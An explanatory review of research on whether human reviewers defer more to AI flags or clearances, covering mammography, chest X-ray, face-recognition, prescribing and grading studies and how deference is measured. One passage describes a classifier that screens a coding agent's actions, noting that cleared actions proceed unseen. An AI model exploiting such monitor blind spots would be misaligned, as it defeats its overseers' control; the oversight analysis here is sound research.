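# Do human reviewers defer more to an AI that flags than to one that clears?

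## What flags and clearances are, and what a reviewer can do with them

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to check items such as medical scans, social media posts, defendants awaiting a bail decision, or commands that another AI is about to run. The AI gives each item one of two verdicts. A *flag* marks the item as suspect, meaning that someone should block it, remove it or investigate further. A *clearance* means that the item is fine and may pass. Some software shows clearances explicitly, but often a clearance is just the absence of a warning. A human *reviewer* may then see the verdict and can change the outcome. Researchers in several fields have reached different conclusions about whether reviewers rely equally on flags and clearances.

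An AI used in German breast cancer screening both flags and clears mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through this programme at 12 sites, where radiologists could choose to read with the AI, called Vara MG. The software tags the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist, before the radiologist has opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist reads first, and an alert appears only if the radiologist finds nothing. The alert marks the suspect region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining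 examinations carry no verdict.

In the group that read with AI support, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them (48%). They passed about 95% of the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" and sent the rest to a conference. These percentages don't show whether radiologists defer more to "normal" tags than to alerts. *Deference* means ending with the AI's verdict where the reviewer alone would have decided otherwise. Most women have no cancer, so the radiologists would have passed nearly all of the examinations tagged "normal" unaided, and nobody knows how many they passed out of deference. Every alert, however, contradicted a decision that the radiologist had just made, so all 1,077 changed assessments were deference. Of these, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, so deference can be a good thing.

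### Eight outcomes

The AI can flag an item or clear it, and either verdict can be right or wrong. A flag on an item that is fine is a *false alarm*. A clearance of an item that is harmful, diseased or in breach of a rule is a *false clearance*. The reviewer can follow or *override* the verdict in each case, which makes eight possible outcomes.

The frequency of each outcome depends first on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, a base rate of 1%, and an AI flags 90% of the harmful items and 5% of the fine ones.

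| AI verdict | Truth | Items | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Harmful | 90 | Harm stopped | Harm gets through |
| Flag | Fine (false alarm) | 495 | Fine item blocked | Fine item passes |
| Clearance | Harmful (false clearance) | 10 | Harm gets through | Harm stopped |
| Clearance | Fine | 9,405 | Fine item passes | Fine item blocked |

The numbers are invented but close to real ones. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews studies of AI in mammography in which cancer rates ranged from 0.64% to 1.22%. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* cites a system that caught 89.7% of cancers and wrongly flagged 3.5% of healthy women.

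The *predictive value* of a type of verdict is the share of those verdicts that are correct. For flags (the positive predictive value), it is 90 out of 585, or 15%. For clearances (the negative predictive value), it is 9,405 out of 9,415, or 99.9%. Most flags are wrong, even though the AI is quite good at telling the two kinds of item apart, because fine items far outnumber problem items and so produce more false alarms than there are correct flags.

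A reviewer who ignored the AI and was always right would still agree with 15% of its flags and 99.9% of its clearances. So a reviewer who agrees with clearances more often than flags may be doing so only because clearances are more often correct, not out of greater deference to them.

Flags can also be more accurate than clearances. If the same AI reviews 10,000 items, half of them harmful, 95% of its flags are correct, compared with 90% of its clearances. The two are equally accurate when about 42% of items are harmful, and laboratory studies often use a higher base rate than that. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), for instance, students watched a gauge that left its safe range in half of the trials. A reviewer who merely tracked accuracy would favour the invented AI's flags at that base rate, but its clearances in a screening clinic.

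The same experiment shows why the rows of the table need separate figures. In one group, where an automated aid sounded many false alarms, students agreed with 93% of the correct alarms and 35% of the false ones. A single agreement rate for flags would have hidden this difference. The 35% may overstate deference, because Dixon and colleagues deliberately made the gauge hard to read, and some students would presumably have misread it without any alarm.

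An AI's designer can partly control the mix of errors by setting the *threshold*, the score above which the AI flags an item. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but raises more false alarms. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, built four alarm systems that were equally good at telling signal from noise and differed only in their thresholds. The system with the highest threshold caught 67% of the events and gave false alarms on 3% of the non-events; the one with the lowest caught 91% and gave false alarms on 15%. With the 10,000 items above, the highest threshold would produce 364 flags, 18% of them correct, and let through 33 harmful items. The lowest would produce 1,576 flags, 6% of them correct, and let through 9. Reviewers therefore apply their habits towards flags to quite different sets of items, depending on a threshold they may know nothing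 about.

### What the reviewer gets to see

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when a risk requires it. They add that a person needs the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to act on it. The person must also see the item, which depends on how the organisation arranges the work.

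In the most open arrangement, the reviewer sees every item with its verdict, as with the "normal" tags in Germany. All eight outcomes are possible. The verdict may affect how carefully the reviewer looks. In the German study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those without a verdict. But the tagged images were also easier, so the tag may not have caused the difference.

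In other systems, the reviewer sees only what the AI has flagged. The reviewer then can't override a clearance, so every false clearance goes through. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, now works roughly this way by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each action the agent is about to take. Actions that the classifier clears go ahead unseen. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if German radiologists stopped reading the "normal" examinations. The reading load would fall by 57%, and the cancer detection rate would still be 16.7% above that of unaided reading, compared with 17.6% in the study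 itself. The missed cancers would include the 20 that radiologists in the AI group found among examinations tagged "normal".

A third possibility is for the reviewer to decide first and get an alert afterwards. The German alerts work like this. An alert can lead a radiologist to recall a woman after finding nothing suspicious, but the software never prompts a radiologist to drop a suspicion. Older prompting tools for mammography relied on a similar rule, under which a reader who had already decided to recall a woman was not to reverse that decision after seeing the prompts. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes this rule and two ways its protection can fail. A reader may break the rule, or may put off a borderline decision until the prompts are on the screen. In the second case, the absence of a prompt can work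 as a clearance, although the designers never meant it as one.

Finally, the AI may read first, with a person checking its marks. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that highlights suspect regions on a head CT scan and reports a probability of bleeding. A clinician then reviews the flags and interprets the images. The software implicitly clears everything it leaves unmarked. The clinician can override such a clearance, but only by searching the unmarked parts of the scan.

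### When a match clears and when it flags

Technical descriptions of an AI often use the terms "positive" and "negative", but a positive can be either a flag or a clearance. In face recognition, a positive is a match. At a passport check, software compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport, and a match clears the traveller. When police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, a match flags the passer-by. Wrongly matching two people is therefore a false clearance at the passport check but a false alarm in the watchlist search. NIST, the US standards institute, noted in a 2019 evaluation of 189 face recognition algorithms that a false match in a one-to-one check may let an impostor in, whereas a false match in a search through many faces may lead to a false accusation.

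Whether a match is a flag or a clearance depends on what the search is used for, not on the search technique. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined searches through many faces in airport transit, for purposes such as access control, where a match lets the traveller through. An officer who trusts "the computer's match" would defer to a clearance in the airport and to a flag on the street.

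Watchlists also show how far a tiny base rate can lower the predictive value of flags. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial, which produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. At an earlier count of 330,000 faces, the only alert had been wrong, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police had a similar rate of false alarms but many more arrests. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the force's false alarm rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, also citing the force, reports ten people wrongly flagged and 962 arrests following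 deployments. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke briefly to the other six.

Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations, or perhaps some did and the cameras missed them. Those misses would be false clearances, which police records would not normally reveal. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* records true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen. For 29 December 2025, it lists 34,400 faces and 11 alerts. It has no column for wanted people who walked past unnoticed, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

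### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for following an automated verdict instead of checking for oneself. It takes two forms, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. An error of *omission* is a failure to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. An error of *commission* is following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. When the AI's task is to flag harmful items, following a false clearance is an error of omission and following a false alarm is an error of commission. Alarm researchers use the parallel terms *reliance*, for holding back when there is no flag, and *compliance*, for acting on one.

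Skitka tested students on a simulated flight task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. The second result has no comparison with unaided work because students without the aid had no false directives to follow.

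Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, compared both forms of automation bias. They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for invented patients, and each patient's list contained one dangerous prescription. When the software failed to warn of it, the students missed it in 77.8% of cases, compared with 49.1% when they had no warning software. When the software raised a false alarm about a safe drug, the students withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without software. The students clearly showed both forms of bias, but because their error rates without software were so different, the two increases don't show whether they deferred more to flags or to clearances.

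Two of the wrong outcomes in the table, overriding a correct flag and overriding a correct clearance, are not automation bias. The students overrode the flag in 8.3% of the scenarios where it was correct. Some misses that look like trust in the AI's silence also have another cause. Alberdi and colleagues point out that false prompts take time and attention to dismiss, so a hurried reader may search the rest of an image less thoroughly and miss something there without deferring to the AI.

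### Four views

One view is that reviewers defer more to flags, because a warning draws attention and calls for a response. A second is that they defer more to clearances, because a clearance lets them stop looking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A third view is that reviewers don't inherently favor either verdict, but learn to discount whichever one the AI has more often got wrong. A fourth is that reviewers will choose whichever decision brings them the least effort, blame or later trouble.

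## How deference is measured, and why one dataset can point both ways

Researchers measure deference in at least six ways, and two measures applied to the same data can give opposite answers about flags and clearances. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, and found no agreed measure. Eight experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, thirteen reported how often people accepted its mistakes, and ten reported how often correct advice changed a wrong first answer. Any of these measures can be used to compare flags with clearances only if researchers calculate it separately for each verdict.

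### Override rates

The simplest measure is the raw override rate:

*raw override rate = verdicts overridden ÷ all verdicts of that type*

An organisation can calculate the override rate from its logs without knowing which verdicts were right. But like the agreement rate, it depends heavily on predictive value, so a high override rate for flags may only mean that most of the flags were wrong.

Researchers who know the truth about each item can count only the AI's mistakes:

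*override rate when the AI is wrong = wrong verdicts overridden ÷ all wrong verdicts of that type*

This removes the effect of predictive value, but it still doesn't show what reviewers would have done alone. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, had 13 US physicians read 750 ultrasound images, once unaided and once with software that marked findings as "Suspected" or "Not Suspected". When the software was wrong, the physicians followed 76% of its false alarms and 70% of its false clearances. (The paper is not quite consistent here. It gives the share of false alarms that physicians overrode as 23%, 24% and 30% in different places.)

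The two figures are similar, but unaided physicians made the two kinds of error at very different rates. Across all the images, they missed 46% of abnormal findings and reported an abnormality in 19% of normal cases. If the same rates applied to the images that the software got wrong, the physicians would have made most of the misses without the software, but only a quarter of the false positives. The software would then have raised the error rate by 24 percentage points when it wrongly cleared an image and by 57 when it wrongly flagged one. That assumption is doubtful, since images that mislead software are probably harder for people too. Morisset and colleagues don't report the unaided error rates on those images, so their 76% and 70% don't show which verdict had more influence.

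### Comparing decisions with and without the AI

Many experiments get around this problem by asking people to decide twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's verdict. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used this method with 46 people who had to tell from a list of symptoms whether a fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One thing researchers can calculate from such data is how often the AI talks people out of a correct answer:

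*share of correct judgments reversed = correct first judgments changed to the AI's wrong verdict ÷ all correct first judgments contradicted by the AI*

Von Felten and colleagues report one minus this share as "relative self-reliance". They also report "relative AI reliance", the share of wrong first judgments that people corrected after receiving correct advice.

A broader measure covers good and bad advice together. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the AI's, given that the person and the AI first disagreed:

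*acceptance given disagreement = P(final decision = AI's verdict | first decision ≠ AI's verdict)*

The closest match to deference as defined here is how often people switch to the AI's verdict after first disagreeing with it. This measure leaves out cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI was relying on it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. People adopted the AI's opposing verdict in 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% where it was wrong, so they generally kept their first answer. The figures combine flags and clearances, so they don't show which verdict moved people more.

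In six of those datasets, Berger and colleagues could see each person's first decision. In the other four, different people had worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance from the difference between the groups:

*inferred acceptance = (share choosing the AI's verdict with AI − share choosing it without) ÷ (1 − share choosing it without)*

The numerator is the change, and the denominator is the largest change possible. The result is a net figure, because people who move away from the AI's verdict cancel out people who move towards it. Berger and colleagues also set the rate to zero for items where the whole control group already agreed with the AI. Nobody could have deferred on those items, so counting them as zero lowers the average.

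In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, false alarms raised students' error rate by 57 percentage points and false clearances raised it by 29. But nearly all the students were right without the false alarm, so it could mislead far more of them than a false clearance could. Under the formula, inferred acceptance is nearly the same for both, at 61% for false alarms and 56% for false clearances.

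The same calculation can show how much deference varies between reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable when reading alone, but only 7 of 30 when an AI had falsely flagged them, a net reversal of 63%. The figure was 22% for moderately experienced readers and zero for very experienced readers. We would therefore learn little about the effect of the verdict itself from a study that tested flags on trainees and clearances on specialists.

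Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also has drawbacks. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so, but in many workplaces the AI's verdict is on the screen from the start. People who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to adopt the AI's than people who have yet to decide. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted 395 of 499 AI diagnoses (79%) that contradicted their own. They also replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong one 46 times, and in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so deference can't explain the change. Some of the 395 changes may also have come from taking a second look. A control group that looked twice without AI could test this.

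A high acceptance rate isn't necessarily a fault. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. If the AI is usually right in disputes over clearances and usually wrong in disputes over flags, the ideal decision-maker will defer more to clearances. Guo and colleagues also separate the loss from accepting too many or too few verdicts from the loss from accepting the wrong ones. Suppose two reviewers initially disagree with the same 100 flags, of which 60 are correct, and each ends up accepting 60. One accepts exactly the correct flags, while the other chooses at random and, on average, accepts 24 false alarms and rejects 24 correct flags.

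### Labels, time and the reviewer's own threshold

Some experiments present the same verdict under different labels, telling some reviewers that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person:

*label effect = share following the verdict when labelled "AI" − share following it when labelled "human"*

The label effect measures people's attitude to AI more than how much the verdict influences them. If flags from either source swayed reviewers equally, the effect would be zero, however often reviewers deferred.

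Time spent is another indirect measure of deference, but cleared items may take less time because they are easier, as in the German screening programme. Less time also doesn't always mean worse decisions. Physicians in the fetal ultrasound study took 23 seconds per image with AI and 40 without it, and they detected 88.5% of abnormal findings with AI and 54.2% without it. Morisset and colleagues don't give separate times for flags and clearances.

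An AI can also change how much evidence a reviewer needs before calling something suspect. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, calls this amount the *criterion*. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate *H* (the share of real signals that a person reports) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of non-signals that the person reports):

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

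*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The quantity *d′* measures how well a person tells signals from non-signals. The criterion, *c*, is lower when the person reports signals more readily. Two people can be equally accurate even if one mostly misses signals and the other mostly raises false alarms.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found such a shift among 290 people who judged whether a group of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without AI help. But people who saw an AI recommendation said "present" on weaker evidence. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who used a tool for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation, showed no clear shift.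 They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got a recommendation without an explanation.

The drop in the participants' criterion shows that AI can change the mix of errors without changing their total. But it may have happened even if people did not defer more when the AI reported a theme than when it reported none. The participants were very cautious without AI. If the AI reported themes more readily than they did, equal deference to both verdicts would have lowered their criterion.

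### Chest X-rays with a sham AI

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed the same radiologists both false alarms and false clearances, and also had them read the same images without AI. Six radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart. In three of the sessions, they saw the word "Abnormal" or "Normal" on each image and heard the experimenter read it out. Five of them believed that the labels came from a real AI, but one of the researchers had chosen every label, including eight false alarms and four false clearances. Bernstein and colleagues left the sixth radiologist, who had seen through the cover story, out of the analysis.

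In one of the three sessions with AI, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, the experimenter said it would be deleted. In the third, the result stayed in the file and a box marked the suspect area on each "Abnormal" image. The table gives the error rates on the twelve wrongly labelled images, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns give the inferred acceptance calculated from these rates.

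| Session | Cancers missed (4 false clearances) | Patients without cancer sent for CT (8 false alarms) | Correct judgments reversed by clearances | Correct judgments reversed by flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) | – | – |
| AI result kept | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) | 31% | 71% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) | 25% | 60% |
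| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) | 18% | 60% |

In the session in which the AI's result stayed in the file, the two verdicts had similar effects when measured in percentage points, with false clearances raising errors by 30 points and false alarms by 35. Measured as a ratio, the clearances look far stronger, because misses rose twelvefold and false positives only 1.7-fold. Measured by the share of correct judgments reversed, the flags look more than twice as strong.

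The two measures disagree because the ratio compares errors made with the AI to errors made without it, while the share reversed compares the correct judgments lost to all the correct judgments radiologists made alone. Radiologists working alone almost never missed the four cancers, so even a modest number of extra misses multiplies the error rate. They already sent about half of the eight patients without cancer for a scan, so false positives could not double. That also left few correct judgments to reverse, and radiologists reversed most of them when the AI flagged the patient.

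The share reversed fits the definition of deference best, since only a radiologist who would have been right alone can defer to a wrong verdict. By that measure, the radiologists deferred more to flags in all three sessions. But they may have been less sure about the cases with false alarms. If half the radiologists would have ordered a scan anyway, the other half were probably close to ordering one, and a small nudge could have been enough. The four cancers were apparently easy to see, so a radiologist who changed a decision on one of them must have given up a firmer opinion.

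Signal detection theory offers a rough way to allow for this, by treating each label as adding or removing a fixed amount of evidence in the radiologist's mind. Converting the error rates with the *z* function gives a shift in judgment of about 1.5 standard deviations for the false clearances and about 1.0 for the false alarms, so the clearances again had the larger effect by this measure. The calculation assumes that radiologists' impressions follow a bell curve, which nobody has checked for these images.

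None of these comparisons is precise. The false-clearance results come from only 20 readings (five radiologists and four images), and the false-alarm results from 40. If radiologists' true miss rate without AI were 16%, the top of its interval, misses would have increased only about twofold instead of twelvefold. If their true false-positive rate without AI were 82%, the flags would have reversed 21% of correct judgments instead of 71%. Bernstein and colleagues also picked the twelve images by hand. They write that they chose cases that radiologists were more likely to get right, which fits the four cancers but hardly fits the eight patients without cancer. The session without AI always came first, so time or familiarity with the task could have contributed to the later changes.

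Keeping the AI's result on file made radiologists somewhat more likely to follow it. The false positive rate was 86.0% when the result stayed in the file and 80.5% when it did not, a statistically significant difference. The difference in the miss rate was slightly larger (33.0% against 26.7%) but not significant, probably because there were half as many readings, so these results don't show that the record affects only flags. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI when the disagreement is on record, although the participants knew that no real patient or lawsuit was involved.

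Boxes appeared only on images labelled "Abnormal", yet the miss rate on images labelled "Normal" fell significantly when boxes were used, from 33.0% to 20.7%. Bernstein and colleagues propose that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, which they could then put into searching the other images. But the session with boxes was always the last of the four, so practice could also explain the improvement.

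### Second readers in Strasbourg

In breast screening, a second reader who sees the first reader's marks is in much the same position as a reviewer of an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which four radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers for mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was a commercial AI for a random half of the cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. The second readers saw boxes around the areas the first reader had found suspicious, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. In half of the cases, they also learned whether the boxes came from the AI or a person.

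Counting each breast separately, the experiment produced 1,760 double readings. The following counts combine AI and human first readers.

| First reader's verdict | Readings | Overturned by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| **All flags** | **710** | **206 (29%)** |
| Correct clearance | 998 | 55 (6%) |
| False clearance | 52 | 20 (38%) |
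| **All clearances** | **1,050** | **75 (7%)** |

Second readers overturned 29% of flags and 7% of clearances, so by the raw override rate they resisted flags about four times as often. But 55% of the flags were wrong, compared with 5% of the clearances. If second readers had overturned right flags at the same rate as right clearances, and wrong flags at the same rate as wrong clearances, they would still have overturned 24% of flags. So about three quarters of the gap comes from the first readers being wrong more often when they flagged than when they cleared.

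Among wrong verdicts alone, the gap is much smaller. Second readers corrected 49% of false alarms and 38% of false clearances. There were only 52 false clearances, so the second figure could easily be anywhere from 25% to 52%, and the real uncertainty is greater because several readings concern the same women. Among correct verdicts, the order reverses, with second readers overturning 4% of flags and 6% of clearances.

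The 49% and 38% don't measure deference either, because the second readers never read these mammograms unaided. Nobody knows how many of the 52 missed cancers they would have found alone. The tasks also differ, because a radiologist corrects a false alarm by dismissing a marked spot and a false clearance by finding an unmarked one. Even among the AI's false alarms, second readers corrected 63% of those on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21% of those on benign masses.

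The results for the AI alone suggest that second readers trusted it less than they trusted colleagues, since they agreed with 80% of its readings and 93% of human ones. Part of this difference arose because the AI raised more false alarms. It correctly passed 71.5% of healthy breasts, while the human first readers averaged 84.5%. Sossavi and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to compare cases in which the first reader was equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the first reader was the AI (95% interval 1.45 to 3.15), mainly because second readers corrected more of its false alarms.

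This scepticism also led second readers to dismiss correct flags in 13 cases, and in all 13 the flag had come from the AI. The extra corrections did not make up for the AI's extra mistakes. Final decisions were correct in 80.8% of cases that the AI read first and 85.0% of those that a radiologist read first.

Second readers were more willing to correct the first reader when they knew it was an AI. They corrected its errors in 19.1% of readings when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. These appear to be shares of all the AI's readings, right or wrong, because they match 84 and 60 corrections in two groups of 440. This comparison isolates the effect of the AI label better than the one between AI and human first readers, whose marks differed in content as well as source. But it doesn't separate flags from clearances, so the label may have changed deference to one, the other or both. Second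 readers knew about the AI for seven of the 13 dismissed cancers and didn't know for the other six, so the label doesn't seem to explain those mistakes. Sossavi and colleagues mention subtle tumours, too many false alarms and badly fitting boxes as possible reasons.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a baseline of reviewers' decisions on the same items without AI. Ideally, the same people would review the items both ways, some starting without the AI and others starting with it. Without a baseline, researchers can only report how often reviewers' final decisions match the AI's.

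The items must also be equally difficult. Raees and Papangelis note that experiments often ignore task difficulty. To compare flags with clearances, unaided reviewers must make errors as often on the items with false alarms as on those with false clearances. Percentage points, ratios and shares reversed would then always rank the two verdicts in the same order, because all three would compare the new error rate with the same unaided rate, and the contradiction in the chest X-ray results would disappear.

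To compare flags and clearances on the same items, researchers could pick items on which unaided reviewers split evenly, then randomly show each reviewer a flag or a clearance. The verdict that moved more people from their unaided choice would have more influence. This works only for ambiguous items, though, and reviewers may defer differently on obvious ones.

The comparison also needs known predictive values, preferably similar ones for flags and clearances. In the chest X-ray study, 84% of the "Abnormal" labels and 90% of the "Normal" labels were correct, which is fairly close. In Strasbourg, 45% of flags and 95% of clearances were correct. Reviewers who notice such a difference have good reason to treat the verdicts differently.

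The kinds of errors an AI makes can change how much people defer to it, even when the total number of errors stays the same. Von Felten and colleagues gave participants advice from two AI models that were each right in half of the cases shown. One model had seen too many dengue cases in training and diagnosed dengue far too often, but nobody had told the participants about this imbalance. After correct advice, people corrected 55% of their wrong first answers with the balanced model and only 12% with the imbalanced one. They also gave up fewer of their correct answers on the imbalanced model's advice, 25% instead of 42%.

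Finally, reviewers should see flags and clearances at the same point in their work. A verdict shown at the start can affect where and how long a reviewer looks, while one shown at the end matters only if the reviewer changes a decision already made. The German screening software shows its tags before the reading and its alerts after it, so even with a perfect unaided baseline, a study could not separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of its timing.

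## The view that reviewers defer more to flags

A flag usually gives the reviewer something to look at. When software marks a possible aneurysm (a weak, bulging spot on an artery in the brain), a radiologist can examine that spot and may then find it hard to dismiss. A clearance points to nothing specific, so it gives the reviewer no new reason to change their mind. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine radiologists in Munich used an AI that marks possible aneurysms. Most liked it because it picked out findings that deserved a closer look.

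Ignoring a warning may also feel worse than heeding one. Heeding a false alarm typically causes some extra work, such as another scan, while dismissing a correct warning may let someone come to serious harm after the reviewer was told of the danger. The Munich radiologists overwhelmingly agreed that catching every aneurysm mattered far more than avoiding false alarms, and two said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a flag they doubted.

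People may also take severity as a sign of competence. In *Brilliant but cruel*, Amabile (1983) showed people excerpts from book reviews, some edited to be more positive or negative without changing the content. They rated negative reviewers as less likeable than positive ones but more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review more highly. An AI that rejects an item might also seem more discerning than one that passes it. But in *Are Critics More Credible*, Kim and Goodman (2023) found that consumers see negative reviewers as less credible than positive ones when the negative reviews break a norm of giving positive feedback. Severity may therefore impress people only where they expect criticism.

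If reviewers defer more to flags, wrong flags should reverse a larger share of their correct decisions than wrong clearances do, provided the items are equally difficult. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, flags did reverse a larger share, but the flagged patients were probably harder to judge.

### Harsh and lenient marks in Greece

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether teachers treat harsh and lenient AI verdicts differently. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark one exercise each. Every teacher saw a student's five answers, a list of which ones were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 attributed to an earlier grader.

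The mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of the five answers correct, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues told a random half of the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

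| First mark | Fair mark | Average error, "human" label | Average error, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was lenient, the label made no significant difference.

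The estimate for lenient marks is much less precise, though, and its interval includes an increase of 0.30 points. The two estimates differ by 0.41 points, and if they were independent, the interval for that difference would be about −0.15 to 0.96. However, Goulas and colleagues found a significant difference when they analysed all the teachers in one model. The label therefore probably matters more for harsh marks, but how much more is unclear.

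The label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It added between 0.44 and 0.53 points of error in each group. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap with those of other teachers.

The experiment shows that an AI label makes teachers defer more to harsh marks, but not that they follow harsh AI marks more than lenient ones. Under the AI label, the remaining error was larger for lenient marks (1.81) than for harsh ones (1.58). This difference was bigger under the human label.

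These errors also don't prove that teachers deferred more to lenient marks, because no group marked the work without seeing a first mark. Some teachers may be reluctant to give any student 2 out of 10. Several wrote that they consider a student's learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading. In the data, a teacher who gave a 4 out of sympathy would look the same as one who had deferred to the 5.

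The headline of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad, since the AI label increased deference only when the mark was harsh. The teachers' average willingness to let an AI grade was also low, at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

A low mark is also only loosely comparable to a flag. A reviewer can see at once whether an AI has flagged an item, but in the Greek experiment every teacher saw the same 5 out of 10 and could tell it was harsh only by working out that the student deserved more. The list of correct answers made this easy. A radiologist looking at a flagged shadow often has no such way to find the right answer.

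### Did the harsh AI seem more competent?

After marking, the teachers rated the first grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions. They also rated how well they understood the reasons for the grade. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor. To estimate how much ran through perceived ability, they multiplied the label's effect on perceived ability by the relationship between perceived ability and the remaining error.

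For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The two shares add up to more than 100% because teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let harsh AI marks stand when they saw the AI as competent and accountable. For lenient marks, they found that teachers' lower opinions of the AI were associated with stronger corrections.

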